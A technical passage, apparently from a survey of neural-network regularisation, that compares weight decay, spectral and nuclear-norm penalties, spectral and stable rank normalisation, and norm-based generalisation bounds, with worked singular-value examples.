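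The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so a norm bound and weight decay aren't guaranteed to give matching solutions, though a toy example can't show how often they differ. *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil, 2020) examines a related case, in which each layer's weights are kept close to their pre-trained values either by penalising the distance or by projecting onto a ball centred on those values. It reports that the equivalence between the two methods known from linear models did not carry over to deep networks, and that projection worked better than the penalties.

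Penalties also make it harder to reach a specific norm, because λ sets only the trade-off between the loss and the norm. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, the goal was to remove half of a network's weights. Finding a suitable penalty coefficient by repeatedly halving it took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can reach the target in one. They recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements, but accept that a penalty may suit a regulariser better. This seems right for weight norms, because someone who needs a guaranteed Lipschitz constant has a particular c in mind, while someone who only wants better test accuracy will tune either c or λ on validation data.

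The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) favours penalties more strongly. It describes weight decay as a way to keep the weights approximately within some radius, and calls this much more robust in practice than satisfying the constraint exactly. It is discussing constraints in general, though, and norm balls are an easy case because a projection that takes little compute can put a matrix back inside the ball after every step. An intermediate option is to penalise only the part of the norm above c, as Delattre and colleagues did in the timing experiment described earlier. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism.

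Even where a matching λ exists, only the minimisers of the two problems match, and training stops after a fixed number of steps, often well short of a minimum. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and λ = 10⁻⁴, which Yoshida and Miyato used at the start of training for some of their networks, weight decay removes one part in 100,000 of each weight per step. A weight that receives no gradient still has 61% of its starting value after 50,000 such steps. A bound has its full effect from the first step. If a few unusual batches push a layer's norm far above the bound, projection removes the excess at once, whereas decay at this rate would need about 70,000 steps to halve it.

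### What each rule does to the singular values

Weight decay multiplies each weight matrix by 1 − ηλ, so every singular value shrinks in the same proportion. Yoshida and Miyato's spectral-norm penalty adds ½λσ1² to the loss for each layer and affects only the largest singular value.

Let u1 and v1 be the unit output and input directions for σ1, so that σ1 = u1ᵀWv1. If W changes by a small amount dW, σ1 changes by u1ᵀ(dW)v1. The directions u1 and v1 also shift, but this has no first-order effect because they already maximise uᵀWv over all unit vectors. So the gradient of σ1 is u1v1ᵀ, and by the chain rule the gradient of ½σ1² is σ1u1v1ᵀ. A gradient step on the penalty ½λσ1² with learning rate η therefore subtracts ηλσ1u1v1ᵀ from W. Since W is the sum of the terms σi·ui·viᵀ, this changes σ1 to (1 − ηλ)σ1 and leaves the other singular values unchanged.

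The table shows one step of each rule on a matrix with singular values 4, 2 and 1, ignoring the gradient of the training loss. It uses ηλ = 0.1, which is far larger than usual, to make the changes visible. The table also includes nuclear-norm decay, which the next part of this section explains.

| Rule | New singular values |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 3.6, 1.8, 0.9 |
| Spectral-norm penalty | 3.6, 2, 1 |
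| Nuclear-norm decay | 3.9, 1.9, 0.9 |
| Spectral bound of 5 | 4, 2, 1 |
| Spectral bound of 3, by clipping | 3, 2, 1 |
| Spectral bound of 3, by rescaling | 3, 1.5, 0.75 |

Yoshida and Miyato's case for their penalty is that weight decay shrinks a layer in all directions, so the layer may lose information about its input. Their penalty limits the largest stretch and barely touches the directions perpendicular to v1. It needs σ1, u1 and v1 at every step, which warm-started power iteration supplies. Yoshida and Miyato set λ to 0.01, a hundred times their value for weight decay. (A later section gives the test accuracies.)

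The gradient formula assumes that σ1 is larger than σ2, because the penalty has no gradient when they are exactly equal. Yoshida and Miyato dismiss this case because rounding errors prevent exact ties. Near-ties are likely, however, because the penalty creates them. At the rate in the table, seven steps reduce the largest singular value from 4 to 1.91, which is below the second, and the penalty then alternates between the two directions.

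The spectral-norm penalty does not set a fixed limit on the spectral norm σ1. If the training loss falls at a rate g as σ1 grows, σ1 stops growing at g/λ, where the penalty's gradient λσ1 equals g. With λ = 0.01, σ1 reaches 2 when g is 0.02 and 4 when g is 0.04, while a bound of 2 would hold in both cases. However, even a mild penalty always has some effect, while a bound has none if it is set too high.

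### Nuclear-norm decay

*Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) replaces the squared Frobenius norm in weight decay with the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. (Newhouse and colleagues use "spectral weight decay" for a different penalty, Yoshida and Miyato's.) After each optimiser step, the method computes UVᵀ, which has the same singular vectors as the weight matrix but every singular value set to 1, and subtracts ηλUVᵀ from the weights. This reduces every singular value by ηλ. With ηλ = 0.1, a singular value of 4 loses 2.5% and a singular value of 1 loses 10%.

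Nuclear-norm decay is close to the opposite of a spectral bound. It shrinks the small singular values, which clipping leaves alone, by the largest proportion, and it mainly lowers the rank. Andriianov and colleagues measure this by effective rank, a count of singular values that gives less weight to small ones. It equals e raised to the entropy of the proportions obtained by dividing each singular value by the sum of them all. For singular values 4, 2 and 1, the effective rank is 2.6, while the stable rank is only 1.3. They prefer effective rank because stable rank can be close to 1 even when many directions matter.

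They trained language models of 124 to 500 million weights with Adam. In a 257-million-weight model, λ = 0.7 cut the mean effective rank by a factor of 2.17 compared with no decay, and raised validation loss by 1.1%. Low rank makes a model easier to compress, because two thin matrices can replace each large one. Allowing a 4% rise in loss, they could compress the 500-million-weight model 1.89-fold after nuclear-norm decay and 1.14-fold after ordinary weight decay. The speedups were smaller, at 1.18-fold and 1.01-fold respectively, and compressed models ran faster than the originals only with large batches.

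The paper also tested regularisation by giving random labels to some of the training examples. On 3,000 MNIST images with 60% of the labels replaced, a plain network reached 45.7% test accuracy with no decay, 45.8% with ordinary weight decay and 63.6% with nuclear-norm decay. With 10% of the labels replaced, the same network reached 88.0% both with nuclear-norm decay and with no decay. For a pre-trained language model, where both penalties acted on the change from the pre-trained weights, nuclear-norm decay's gains over ordinary weight decay reached 4.6 points at 60% noise. All these figures come from the end of a fixed training run. Stopping early on clean validation data might have helped every method, but the researchers assumed such data would not be available for early stopping, although they did use clean validation accuracy to choose the decay strengths.

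The results were weaker in two settings. With Muon, lowering the rank raised the loss steeply. Applying the decay only during a short fine-tuning run after ordinary pre-training also raised the loss much more, for the same rank, than applying it throughout.

### Rescaling between layers

ReLU satisfies φ(ax) = aφ(x) for any positive number a, so multiplying one layer's weights and biases by a and dividing the next layer's weights by a does not change the function the network computes. Two ReLU networks can therefore compute the same function with very different layer norms.

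Weight decay favours the value of a that gives two consecutive layers equal Frobenius norms. Suppose the norms are 8 and 0.5, so the sum of their squares is 64.25. With a = ¼, both norms become 2 and the sum drops to 8, the lowest value that any a can give. In general, for norms A and B, the minimum of ½(A² + B²) over a is AB. At this minimum, weight decay therefore penalises the product of the two norms, which is what the layer-product bound depends on.

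*PathProx* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this result for single units. Of all the weights that produce the same function, those with the smallest sum of squares give each ReLU unit incoming and outgoing weight vectors of equal length. Weight decay then amounts to a penalty on the product of the two lengths, which is an upper limit on the unit's Lipschitz constant. A penalty on plain lengths, unlike one on squared lengths, can also push whole units to exactly zero. Yang and colleagues note that ordinary gradient descent with weight decay seldom finds such sparse solutions, while their algorithm, which minimises the product form directly, finds them much faster. This is further evidence that a finite training run may not reach the minimum of the penalised problem.

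Separate caps on each layer treat the two versions of the network differently. With a Frobenius cap of 4, the projection would halve the layer of norm 8, and the network's output with it. It would leave the balanced version, with norms of 2 and 2, unchanged, although both versions compute the same function. The caps still allow this function, since training could find its balanced version. In a plain ReLU network of L layers, any function whose layer norms multiply to at most c^L has a version in which every layer has norm at most c. For such functions, the caps only limit which versions training can pass through. Capping every layer except the last would not restrict the functions a plain ReLU network can represent, because the last layer could grow to make up for the others.

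Normalisation layers can make the loss independent of a matrix's scale. Weight decay then works mainly by controlling the size of the training steps (see the section on normalisation layers).

### Factorised layers

Some layers store a weight matrix as a product W = UVᵀ. This saves memory if U and V are thin. It also happens in transformers, where attention multiplies a query matrix by a key matrix. Weight decay normally acts on the factors U and V, and this changes its effect on W:

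½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) ≥ nuclear norm of UVᵀ, with Frobenius norms on the left

Half the sum of the factors' squared Frobenius norms equals the nuclear norm of their product when the factors share the singular values evenly. If W has singular values 4, 2 and 1, each factor then has singular values 2, √2 and 1. Each squared Frobenius norm is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so half their sum is 7, which is also the nuclear norm of W. The argument is the same as for two ReLU layers, with each singular value treated as a separate product to balance. Decay on the factors therefore acts on W like nuclear-norm decay, even though the engineer chose a squared Frobenius penalty.

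Khodak, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2021), in *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers*, checked this on ResNet20, a small image classifier, and found the two sides nearly equal throughout training, for several ranks and starting points. They proposed penalising the squared Frobenius norm of the product, ‖UVᵀ‖², which they call Frobenius decay. This gave better models than decay on the factors. Andriianov and colleagues report gains for the nuclear norm, but Khodak and colleagues were mostly training networks whose factors already limited the rank, so there was less to gain from encouraging low rank further.

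### When weight decay becomes a hard bound

With some optimisers, weight decay does enforce a limit. Suppose each update has the form

W ← (1 − ηλ)W + ηO

where the optimiser's direction O always has norm at most b. By the triangle inequality, the new norm is at most (1 − ηλ)w + ηb, where w is the old norm. If b is 1, the worst case stops growing when w = w(1 − λη) + η, which gives w = 1/λ. For general b the limit is b/λ. The learning rate cancels out, so it affects how quickly the weights approach the limit but not where the limit is.

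With λ = 0.1, η = 0.02 and b = 1, the limit is 10. A matrix that starts with norm 15 has norm at most 15 × 0.998 + 0.02 = 14.99 after one step. The excess over 10 shrinks by at least 0.2% per step, so it halves within about 350 steps. A matrix that starts inside the limit stays inside. Chen, Li and Liu (2025) prove this for any norm in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, provided ηλ is at most 1. The result doesn't depend on the loss or on the noise in the gradients, and O need not point downhill. It does require the norm of O to be at most b, and plain gradient descent has no such b because a gradient can be arbitrarily large.

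For Muon's updates the spectral norm is about 1, so b = 1 and the limit on the weights' spectral norm is 1/λ, the same radius that the Frank-Wolfe argument gave. Chen and colleagues also show that, under their conditions, Muon converges to a point where no small move within the ball of that radius lowers the loss to first order. The decay then behaves like a constraint, equivalent to a penalty that is zero inside the ball and infinite outside.

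Shrinking the weights at every step leaves the solution inside the ball unchanged because Muon's update is full-sized however small the gradient is. When decay moves the weights off a minimum, a small gradient appears, and Muon turns it into a full-sized step back. Noise weakens this effect because, near a minimum, it largely determines the direction of each update, so the steps partly cancel. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the gradient noise vanishes. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) points out that decay may pull a model away from points where the gradient is zero, while projection leaves such points alone if they meet the bound. It concludes that an explicit norm constraint does not make weight decay redundant.

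AdamW scales each weight's step separately, which limits the size of individual weights rather than singular values. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that under mild conditions on the learning rates and momentum settings, if full-batch training with AdamW converges, it converges to a KKT point of the problem in which every weight is at most 1/λ in absolute value, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. This bound only weakly limits the spectral norm. With λ = 0.1, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix could have every entry equal to 10 and a spectral norm of 10,000, whereas the limit with Muon would be 10. When Chen and colleagues compared attention matrices from a language model with 500 million weights, the singular values were visibly limited under Muon but not under AdamW.

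Whether the limit matters in practice depends on λ. Chen and colleagues tested it on real networks with λ = 2 and λ = 4, which give limits of 0.5 and 0.25. Singular values that started above the limit in a ResNet-18 fell below it within about 400 steps and stayed there, and the limit also held on ImageNet and in language models. But common values of λ are far smaller. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) used at most 0.2, which gives a limit of 5 or more, and Andriianov and colleagues used 0.1 for their comparison of optimisers, which gives 10. A square matrix with the common He initialisation starts with a spectral norm of about 2.8, well below these limits. (*Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* gives √2, but that is the root-mean-square singular value.)

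Under Muon with weight decay, the weights also approach their norm ceiling slowly. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, a matrix whose largest singular value starts at 2.8 could reach at most about 7.4 after 10,000 steps, and only if every update pushed in the same direction. If the updates were instead independent and random, shrinkage and updates would balance at a root-mean-square singular value of √(η/2λ), or about 0.07. Real training falls between these extremes, and the lower figure depends on the learning rate, as expected of a soft penalty. At common values of λ, Muon's weight decay therefore acts mostly as ordinary shrinkage, with a ceiling far above the weights' usual size.

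The ceiling is still useful because it lets theorists prove convergence without assuming bounded gradients, a benefit that *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* stresses. Newhouse and colleagues suspect that it also helps explain why, across 1,600 small image classifiers and 800 small transformers, weight decay reached a better loss at a lower Lipschitz bound with Muon than with AdamW. An engineer who wants a ceiling of c can set λ to 1/c. For c = 1, this gives λ = 1, ten times the value in the comparison of optimisers, so the decay shrinks every singular value ten times as fast, including the small ones that a cap would leave unchanged.

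## How norm bounds compare with spectral normalisation

Weight decay and norm bounds change the stored weights, whereas spectral normalisation changes the matrix that the layer multiplies by. Training keeps an unrestricted matrix W for each layer, but the layer uses W/σ1, where σ1 is the largest singular value of W, so its effective spectral norm is always 1.

*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced spectral normalisation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator scores images as real or generated. The generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, which gives the change to each pixel that would make an image look more real. If the real and generated images don't overlap, a discriminator can separate them perfectly.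 Its output is then flat around every image, so the generator gets a gradient of zero. The slope can also be too steep, because the ideal score is the logarithm of a ratio of two probability densities, and nothing limits how fast that changes. Limiting the discriminator's Lipschitz constant prevents steep slopes. It also keeps the scores moderate, which makes flat regions less likely.

An earlier remedy, the gradient penalty, pushes the discriminator's slope towards 1 only at points between real and generated images, and those points move as the generator changes. A limit on the weights bounds the slope at every input.

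### One training step

Each layer keeps its matrix W and a vector u, which starts out random. At every update, the program does the following:

1. Run one round of power iteration from the stored u: set v to Wᵀu scaled to length 1, then set u to Wv scaled to length 1.
2. Estimate the spectral norm as σ = uᵀWv.
3. Run the layer with W/σ.
4. Send the gradient back through the division to W, and let the optimiser update W.

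With this warm start, one round per update is enough. In a seven-layer discriminator, Miyato and colleagues found that the effective norms mostly stayed between 1 and 1.05, though two layers were off by more than 0.1 early in training. On CIFAR-10, training took 10–20% longer than with weight normalisation, which rescales each row of W to a fixed length. After training, the program can compute W/σ once and store it, so the finished network runs at its usual speed.

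The division changes the gradient. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the effective matrix W/σ1. The gradient with respect to W is

(1/σ1) × (G − s·u1v1ᵀ)

where s is the sum of the entrywise products of G and W/σ1. It measures how fast the loss would change if the whole effective matrix grew in proportion.

Suppose W has singular values 4, 2 and 1, so the effective ones are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If the loss would fall as the first effective value grew, G has −1 in that direction and zeros elsewhere. Then s is −1, the two terms cancel and the gradient is zero, because the first effective value can't exceed 1. If the loss would fall as the second effective value grew, s is −0.5. Gradient descent then raises the stored σ2 and lowers the stored σ1 by half as much. Both changes increase the second effective value, σ2/σ1.

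Miyato and colleagues interpret the term s·u1v1ᵀ as a penalty on the top singular direction whose strength depends on the data. When larger outputs would reduce the loss, the term pushes σ1 down, which discourages the layer from relying on a single direction. Yoshida and Miyato's spectral-norm penalty pulls σ1 down at a rate that doesn't depend on the data. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) accordingly classes the spectral-norm penalty as explicit regularisation and spectral normalisation as implicit.

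### Differences from a spectral bound

A norm bound of 1 leaves a matrix with singular values 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 unchanged, whereas spectral normalisation rescales them to 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Spectral normalisation therefore restricts the weights to a norm sphere, where the largest singular value is always 1, so a layer can't become weak in every direction even if that would fit the data better. Miyato and colleagues wanted the extra sensitivity because a discriminator has to respond to differences between inputs. In a classifier, scaling up small matrices could also amplify noise.

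A norm bound corrects the weights after the update and does not change the gradient. If an update pushes the top singular value over the cap, the projection removes the excess. Under spectral normalisation, a gradient that would only raise the top singular value produces no update, as in the example above.

Spectral normalisation also leaves the scale of the stored matrix free. Multiplying that matrix by ten, so that singular values of 4, 2 and 1 become 40, 20 and 10, doesn't change the layer's output, but it makes the gradient ten times smaller. With plain gradient descent, the matrix's relative change per step is then a hundred times smaller, so the stored norm still affects the effective learning rate.

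The stored norm also tends to grow, because the gradient is orthogonal to W and so each gradient step makes W slightly longer. Li derives the growth rate for weights whose scale doesn't affect the loss. Under plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, their Frobenius norm eventually grows as the fourth root of the number of steps. Under Muon it grows as the square root, because Muon's steps don't shrink as the weights grow. Li calls exact scale invariance a strong idealisation for ordinary transformers, but a layer that uses W/σ1 has it by construction, apart from errors in estimating σ1. With a norm bound, the layer uses the stored weights directly, so their norm can't grow without changing the layer.

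The two ideas can be combined. *Echo* (2026), which describes an associative-memory method, divides a matrix by max(1, σ1) inside the forward pass. This caps the norm at 1 without scaling small matrices up, and leaves the stored weights unrestricted. Newhouse and colleagues use "spectral normalization" differently, to mean dividing the stored weights by σ1 after each update. This projects the weights onto a norm sphere, and no gradient passes through the division.

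### Adding a scale back

An engineer can multiply the normalised matrix W/σ1 by a learned number γ, which makes the layer's spectral norm |γ|. If γ is unrestricted, this removes the limit on the norm, because any nonzero matrix equals its spectral norm times its normalised version. Normalisation then changes only the path of training, because the scale and shape of the matrix are learned separately.

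That change can still help. Miyato and colleagues tried a learned γ in a discriminator that also had a gradient penalty to control its slope. The Inception score, which uses a trained classifier to reward recognisable and varied images, rose from 6.68 to 7.20 with a standard convolutional network, but only from 7.80 to 7.85 with a residual one, which is within the noise. When they normalised by the Frobenius norm instead, training collapsed early.

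Limiting the scale keeps a bound. *Echo* restricts its learned scale to between 1 and 1.5, so applying the matrix twice can enlarge a vector by a factor of at most 2.25. *NN-Based FeFET Compact Modeling for SPICE Simulation* (2026) instead uses fixed scales in a small network fitted to measurements of a ferroelectric transistor. The network could not produce the required output with a norm of 1 in every layer, so it uses scales of 1, 1 and 2 in its hidden layers and 4 at the output. Its input layer has no normalisation, so these scales don't bound the whole network.

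### What happened in GANs, and why

Miyato and colleagues argue that the spectral norm suits a discriminator better than the Frobenius norm because a large stretch in one direction doesn't reduce the stretch allowed in others. A matrix with a Frobenius norm of 1 can stretch one direction by 1, or a hundred directions by 0.1 each, while a matrix with a spectral norm of 1 can stretch all hundred by 1. Under a Frobenius bound, a discriminator that needs a strong response will therefore tend to use few directions, and it may miss ways in which generated images differ from real ones. Consistent with this, in the first five layers of the trained networks, weight normalisation left most of the squared singular values concentrated in a few directions, while spectral normalisation spread them more broadly.

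On CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation gave an Inception score of 7.42, against 6.84 for weight normalisation and 6.68 for a gradient penalty. Orthonormal regularisation, a penalty that pushes all singular values towards 1, came closest at 7.40. On STL-10, which has larger and more varied images, orthonormal regularisation scored 8.56 against 8.28 for spectral normalisation after the same number of updates. With residual networks and a different loss, spectral normalisation scored highest on both datasets. It also worked across six optimiser settings, including some where the gradient penalty failed. On ImageNet, GANs with no normalisation or with layer normalisation collapsed early, while those with spectral normalisation kept improving after those with orthonormal regularisation had levelled off.

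Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2020), in *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs*, attribute part of this success to better-behaved gradients. The gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to one layer's effective matrix is the outer product of the layer's input and the signal backpropagated from later layers. If every layer has norm 1, activations are 1-Lipschitz and there are no biases, the layer's input has length at most ‖x‖, where x is the network's input, and the backpropagated signal has length at most 1. The gradient's Frobenius norm is therefore at most ‖x‖ for one layer and √L × ‖x‖ for all L layers together. A small Lipschitz constant for the whole network would not guarantee these bounds, since it limits only the score's sensitivity to the input.

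Normalisation also keeps weights from becoming too small. For a matrix with independent, symmetric random entries, Lin and colleagues prove that the entries of the normalised matrix have variance at most 1 divided by the larger of its two dimensions. This resembles LeCun initialisation, which gives weights a variance of 1 divided by the number of inputs so that signals keep their size from layer to layer. Unlike initialisation, which sets the variance only at the start, normalisation maintains it throughout training.

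Miyato and colleagues divided a convolution's weights by the norm of the rearranged kernel, a shortcut that can underestimate the layer's true norm. Lin and colleagues found that dividing by the true norm, as the Lipschitz argument requires, did worse without extra tuning, and their analysis explains why. For the 3 × 3 kernel of ones, the shortcut is three times too low, so dividing by the true norm makes the weights three times smaller. Over seven such layers, the output would be about 2,200 times smaller, and the gradients would shrink with it. Miyato and colleagues suggest that the shortcut differs from the true norm only by a fixed factor, but the factor depends on the kernel. The version that made GANs stable therefore doesn't guarantee a 1-Lipschitz discriminator. Lin and colleagues say that gradient control should not be the only reason for its success.

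### Stable rank normalisation

Dividing a weight matrix by σ1 fixes its spectral norm at 1 but, like any rescaling, doesn't change its stable rank. For example, a matrix with singular values 4, 2 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.31 before and after the division. Sanyal, Torr and Dokania (2019) wanted to control both quantities in *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs*, because some generalisation bounds grow with both the spectral norms and the stable ranks of the layers.

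They also connect stable rank to noise. If random noise with independent, unit-variance entries enters a linear layer, the expected squared length of the output is the squared Frobenius norm. An input of length 1 produces an output of squared length at most σ1². The output's noise-to-signal ratio is therefore at least the stable rank, so a matrix with a high stable rank can't suppress noise relative to the signal. This is only a lower limit, and a low stable rank doesn't guarantee that the useful signal lies along the top singular direction.

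Their algorithm sets the spectral norm to 1 and caps the stable rank at a chosen r:

1. Estimate σ1, u1 and v1 by power iteration and divide W by σ1.
2. Subtract u1v1ᵀ, which leaves a remainder R containing all the other directions.
3. If the Frobenius norm of R is at most √(r − 1), use W/σ1 as it is.
4. Otherwise, scale R down to a Frobenius norm of √(r − 1) and add u1v1ᵀ back.

The result has a top singular value of 1, and its squared singular values sum to 1 + (r − 1) = r, so its stable rank is r. For our matrix and r = 1.2, R has singular values 0.5 and 0.25 and a Frobenius norm of 0.56. Step 4 multiplies R by 0.8, so the result has singular values 1, 0.4 and 0.2. The steps after power iteration add very little computation.

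Sanyal and colleagues prove that steps 2 to 4 give the nearest matrix, in Frobenius distance, that has stable rank r and the same top singular value. The proof doesn't cover the division by σ1. That division moves the matrix further than clipping would, so the full procedure doesn't give the nearest matrix that meets both conditions.

Stable rank normalisation was tested on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small images in 100 classes, with five kinds of image classifier and five runs of each. The target stable rank r was 30% or 50% of each matrix's smaller dimension. On a 110-layer residual network, test accuracy was 72.4% with ordinary training, 71.5% with spectral normalisation and about 73.2% with stable rank normalisation. The method beat ordinary training on all five networks and spectral normalisation on four, with a tie on AlexNet. Most of these networks used batch norm, which can undo an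 overall rescaling of a layer, so dividing by σ1 restricted them less than it seems to.

The larger effect was on memorisation. A network can fit randomly labelled training images only by memorising the labels. After 50 passes through such data at a low learning rate, a wide residual network got 1.2% of the labels wrong with ordinary training, 17.2% with spectral normalisation and 29.0% with stable rank normalisation at the 30% setting. Resistance to random labels did not always mean better accuracy on real ones. In a similar low-learning-rate test with correct labels and weight decay, accuracy was 71.35% with spectral normalisation, 70.6% with stable rank normalisation and 70.4% with ordinary training. Without weight decay, all were within half a point.

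In GANs, the method conflicts with Miyato and colleagues' argument for keeping many directions in use, and the results suggest a compromise. With r at 70% of the smaller dimension, the Inception score on CIFAR-10 rose from 8.22 to 8.53. At 10%, the discriminator could no longer tell real images from generated ones, and the score fell sharply. On CIFAR-100, the Inception score dropped slightly, from 9.04 to 8.85, but the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of real and generated images, improved from 23.2 to 19.55 (lower is better).

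### Seven methods on one matrix

The table shows the effect of applying each method once to a matrix with singular values 4, 2 and 1, ignoring the gradient of the training loss. All caps are 2, and weight decay and the spectral-norm penalty use ηλ = 0.1. An eighth row shows stable rank normalisation with r = 1.2 for comparison. Full orthogonalisation sets every singular value to 1.

| Method | New singular values | Frobenius norm | Stable rank | What it preserves |
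|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 1 | 4.58 | 1.31 | Everything |
| Frobenius rescaling | 1.75, 0.87, 0.44 | 2 | 1.31 | Ratios between singular values |
| Spectral clipping | 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 2.25 | Values at or below the cap |
| Spectral rescaling | 2, 1, 0.5 | 2.29 | 1.31 | Ratios |
| Weight decay | 3.6, 1.8, 0.9 | 4.12 | 1.31 | Ratios |
| Spectral-norm penalty | 3.6, 2, 1 | 4.24 | 1.39 | All values except the largest |
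| Spectral normalisation | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.15 | 1.31 | Ratios |
| Stable rank normalisation | 1, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.2 | Ratios among all but the largest |
| Full orthogonalisation | 1, 1, 1 | 1.73 | 3 | Singular directions only |

All the methods keep the matrix's singular directions. Weight decay and the spectral-norm penalty would shrink the matrix again at the next step, while the other methods would not change it further.

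Orthogonalisation discards the most, since it makes a direction the layer barely used as strong as its main one. This can hurt when a layer has more directions than it needs. When Miyato and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of a discriminator, image quality deteriorated with orthonormal regularisation but not with spectral normalisation. In Newhouse and colleagues' experiments on a small CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Muon, dividing by σ1 or capping the singular values came within one percentage point of the weight-decay baseline, while orthogonalising the weights came only within four.

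## What theory says norm bounds do for generalisation

A norm bound restricts training to the class of networks of a given shape whose layers have norm at most c. Learning theorists usually limit the generalisation gap for such a class with a uniform convergence bound, which holds for every network in the class at once. This guarantee therefore covers whichever network training finds, regardless of how the optimiser reached it.

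### Fitting random signs

Most of these bounds rest on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. Take m training inputs x1, …, xm and toss a coin for each to get a sign si, either +1 or −1. Then find the function f in the class whose outputs match the signs best, and average the result over all possible coin tosses:

complexity = average over signs of the maximum over f of (1/m) × [s1·f(x1) + … + sm·f(xm)]

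A class with only one function has complexity 0, because the function's correlation with random signs averages to zero. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 has complexity 1.

For classifiers, the link to test error runs through the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, start from a standard theorem. For a margin γ chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every f in the class satisfies

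error on new data ≤ training error at margin γ + 2 × complexity + 3√(ln(1/δ)/2m)

The training error at margin γ counts 1 for a misclassified example, 0 for an example with a margin of at least γ, and a value in between for the rest. The complexity is that of the network class after this scoring is applied to its outputs. For networks with a single output, it is at most the complexity of the class before scoring, divided by γ. The last term is small, about 0.02 for 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, so the tightness of the guarantee depends mainly on the complexity.

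For linear predictors the calculation takes two steps. Let f(x) = w·x, where w has length at most M and every input has length at most B. The best w for a given set of signs points along the signed sum s1x1 + … + smxm, so the maximum is M/m times the length of that sum. The squared length of the sum averages to the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs, at most mB², because the cross terms between different examples have random signs and average to zero. This gives

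complexity ≤ MB/√m

The bound does not depend on the number of weights. With M = 10, B = 1 and 10,000 examples, the complexity is at most 0.1 whether the predictor has ten weights or ten million. In *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) asked whether norm limits can also bound the complexity of deep networks independently of their size.

### Peeling a deep network

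Consider a ReLU network with L layers, no biases and one output, where the matrix in layer j has Frobenius norm at most Fj. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, bounded its complexity by removing one layer at a time, starting from the output:

1. The last layer is a linear predictor on the activations below it, so its best setting points along their signed sum. It contributes a factor FL.
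2. In the layer below, each unit adds to the squared length of that sum in proportion to the squared length of its weight row. The Frobenius norm limits the total of these squared lengths, so the best choice gives the whole allowance to one unit. Extra units therefore don't help, and the width drops out.
3. The ReLU cannot increase differences, so it can be taken off. But the signed sum might be large in either the positive or the negative direction, and allowing for both costs a factor of 2.
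4. Repeating this down to the inputs leaves the linear calculation.

Each layer costs a factor of 2, so the complexity is at most of order

2^L × B × F1 × F2 × … × FL / √m

The choice of norm matters for step 2. Max-norm, which Hinton and colleagues used with dropout, caps the length of each unit's incoming weight vector but does not limit the total over units. The 2015 bound then gains a factor of √h for every layer but one, where h is the width. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that some growth with width is unavoidable. They replace a unit with h identical copies and add a new unit that averages them, which leaves the output unchanged. The averaging unit has h incoming weights of 1/h each, so its weight vector has length only 1/√h. If the cap is 1 and h is 800, the network can scale its output up by a factor of about 28 without exceeding the cap. With three or more layers and unlimited width,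 networks under any max-norm cap can fit any labels on any number of points. Max-norm may still help in practice, but it gives no guarantee that is independent of the width.

Golowich and colleagues removed most of the cost of step 3. They apply the peeling argument to the exponential of λ times the signed sum, and take the logarithm at the end. The factors of 2 then accumulate inside the logarithm, where 2^L becomes L ln 2. The result contains one term that shrinks as λ grows, (L ln 2)/λ, and one that grows with it, λV/2, where V = (F1 × … × FL)² × mB². Choosing λ to balance them gives √(2 ln 2 × L × V), and the full theorem is

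complexity ≤ (√(2 ln 2 × L) + 1) × B × F1 × … × FL / √m

For five layers the factor in front is 3.6 instead of 32. For fifty it is 9.3 instead of about 10^15.

The bound still contains the product of the layers' norms. If every layer has Frobenius norm 2, the product is 2^L again, and Golowich and colleagues prove that a bound based only on the size of each layer's norm must generally contain such a product. They can also remove the factor √L if the product of the spectral norms is not too small. If the spectral and Frobenius products are within a fixed factor of each other over many layers, some layer must have nearly equal spectral and Frobenius norms, so its weight matrix is nearly rank 1. A rank-1 layer passes on a single number, so everything after it is a function of one variable, and such functions add little complexity. However, the resulting bound shrinks more slowly with the number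 of examples m. For 50,000 examples, it divides by m^(1/4) ≈ 15 instead of √m ≈ 224.

Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, avoids the slower rate by using limits on both norms of every layer. Let R(d) be the product of the spectral limits of the first d layers divided by the product of their Frobenius limits, with R(0) = 1. The theorem replaces the factor in front with

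15 × √(R(0) + R(1) + … + R(L − 1))

If every layer has a Frobenius limit twice its spectral limit, the ratios are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their sum stays below 2 at any depth. Because the sum is at least 1 and the new factor includes a constant of 15, the new factor is smaller than the old one only for networks with more than about 140 layers.

### Bounds built on spectral norms

Frobenius products are pessimistic for wide layers, whose Frobenius norm is usually many times their spectral norm. Bartlett and colleagues proved a bound in which only the spectral norms multiply. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap between the error on new data and the training error at margin γ is at most

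(B / γ√m) × σ1(W1) × … × σ1(WL) × T

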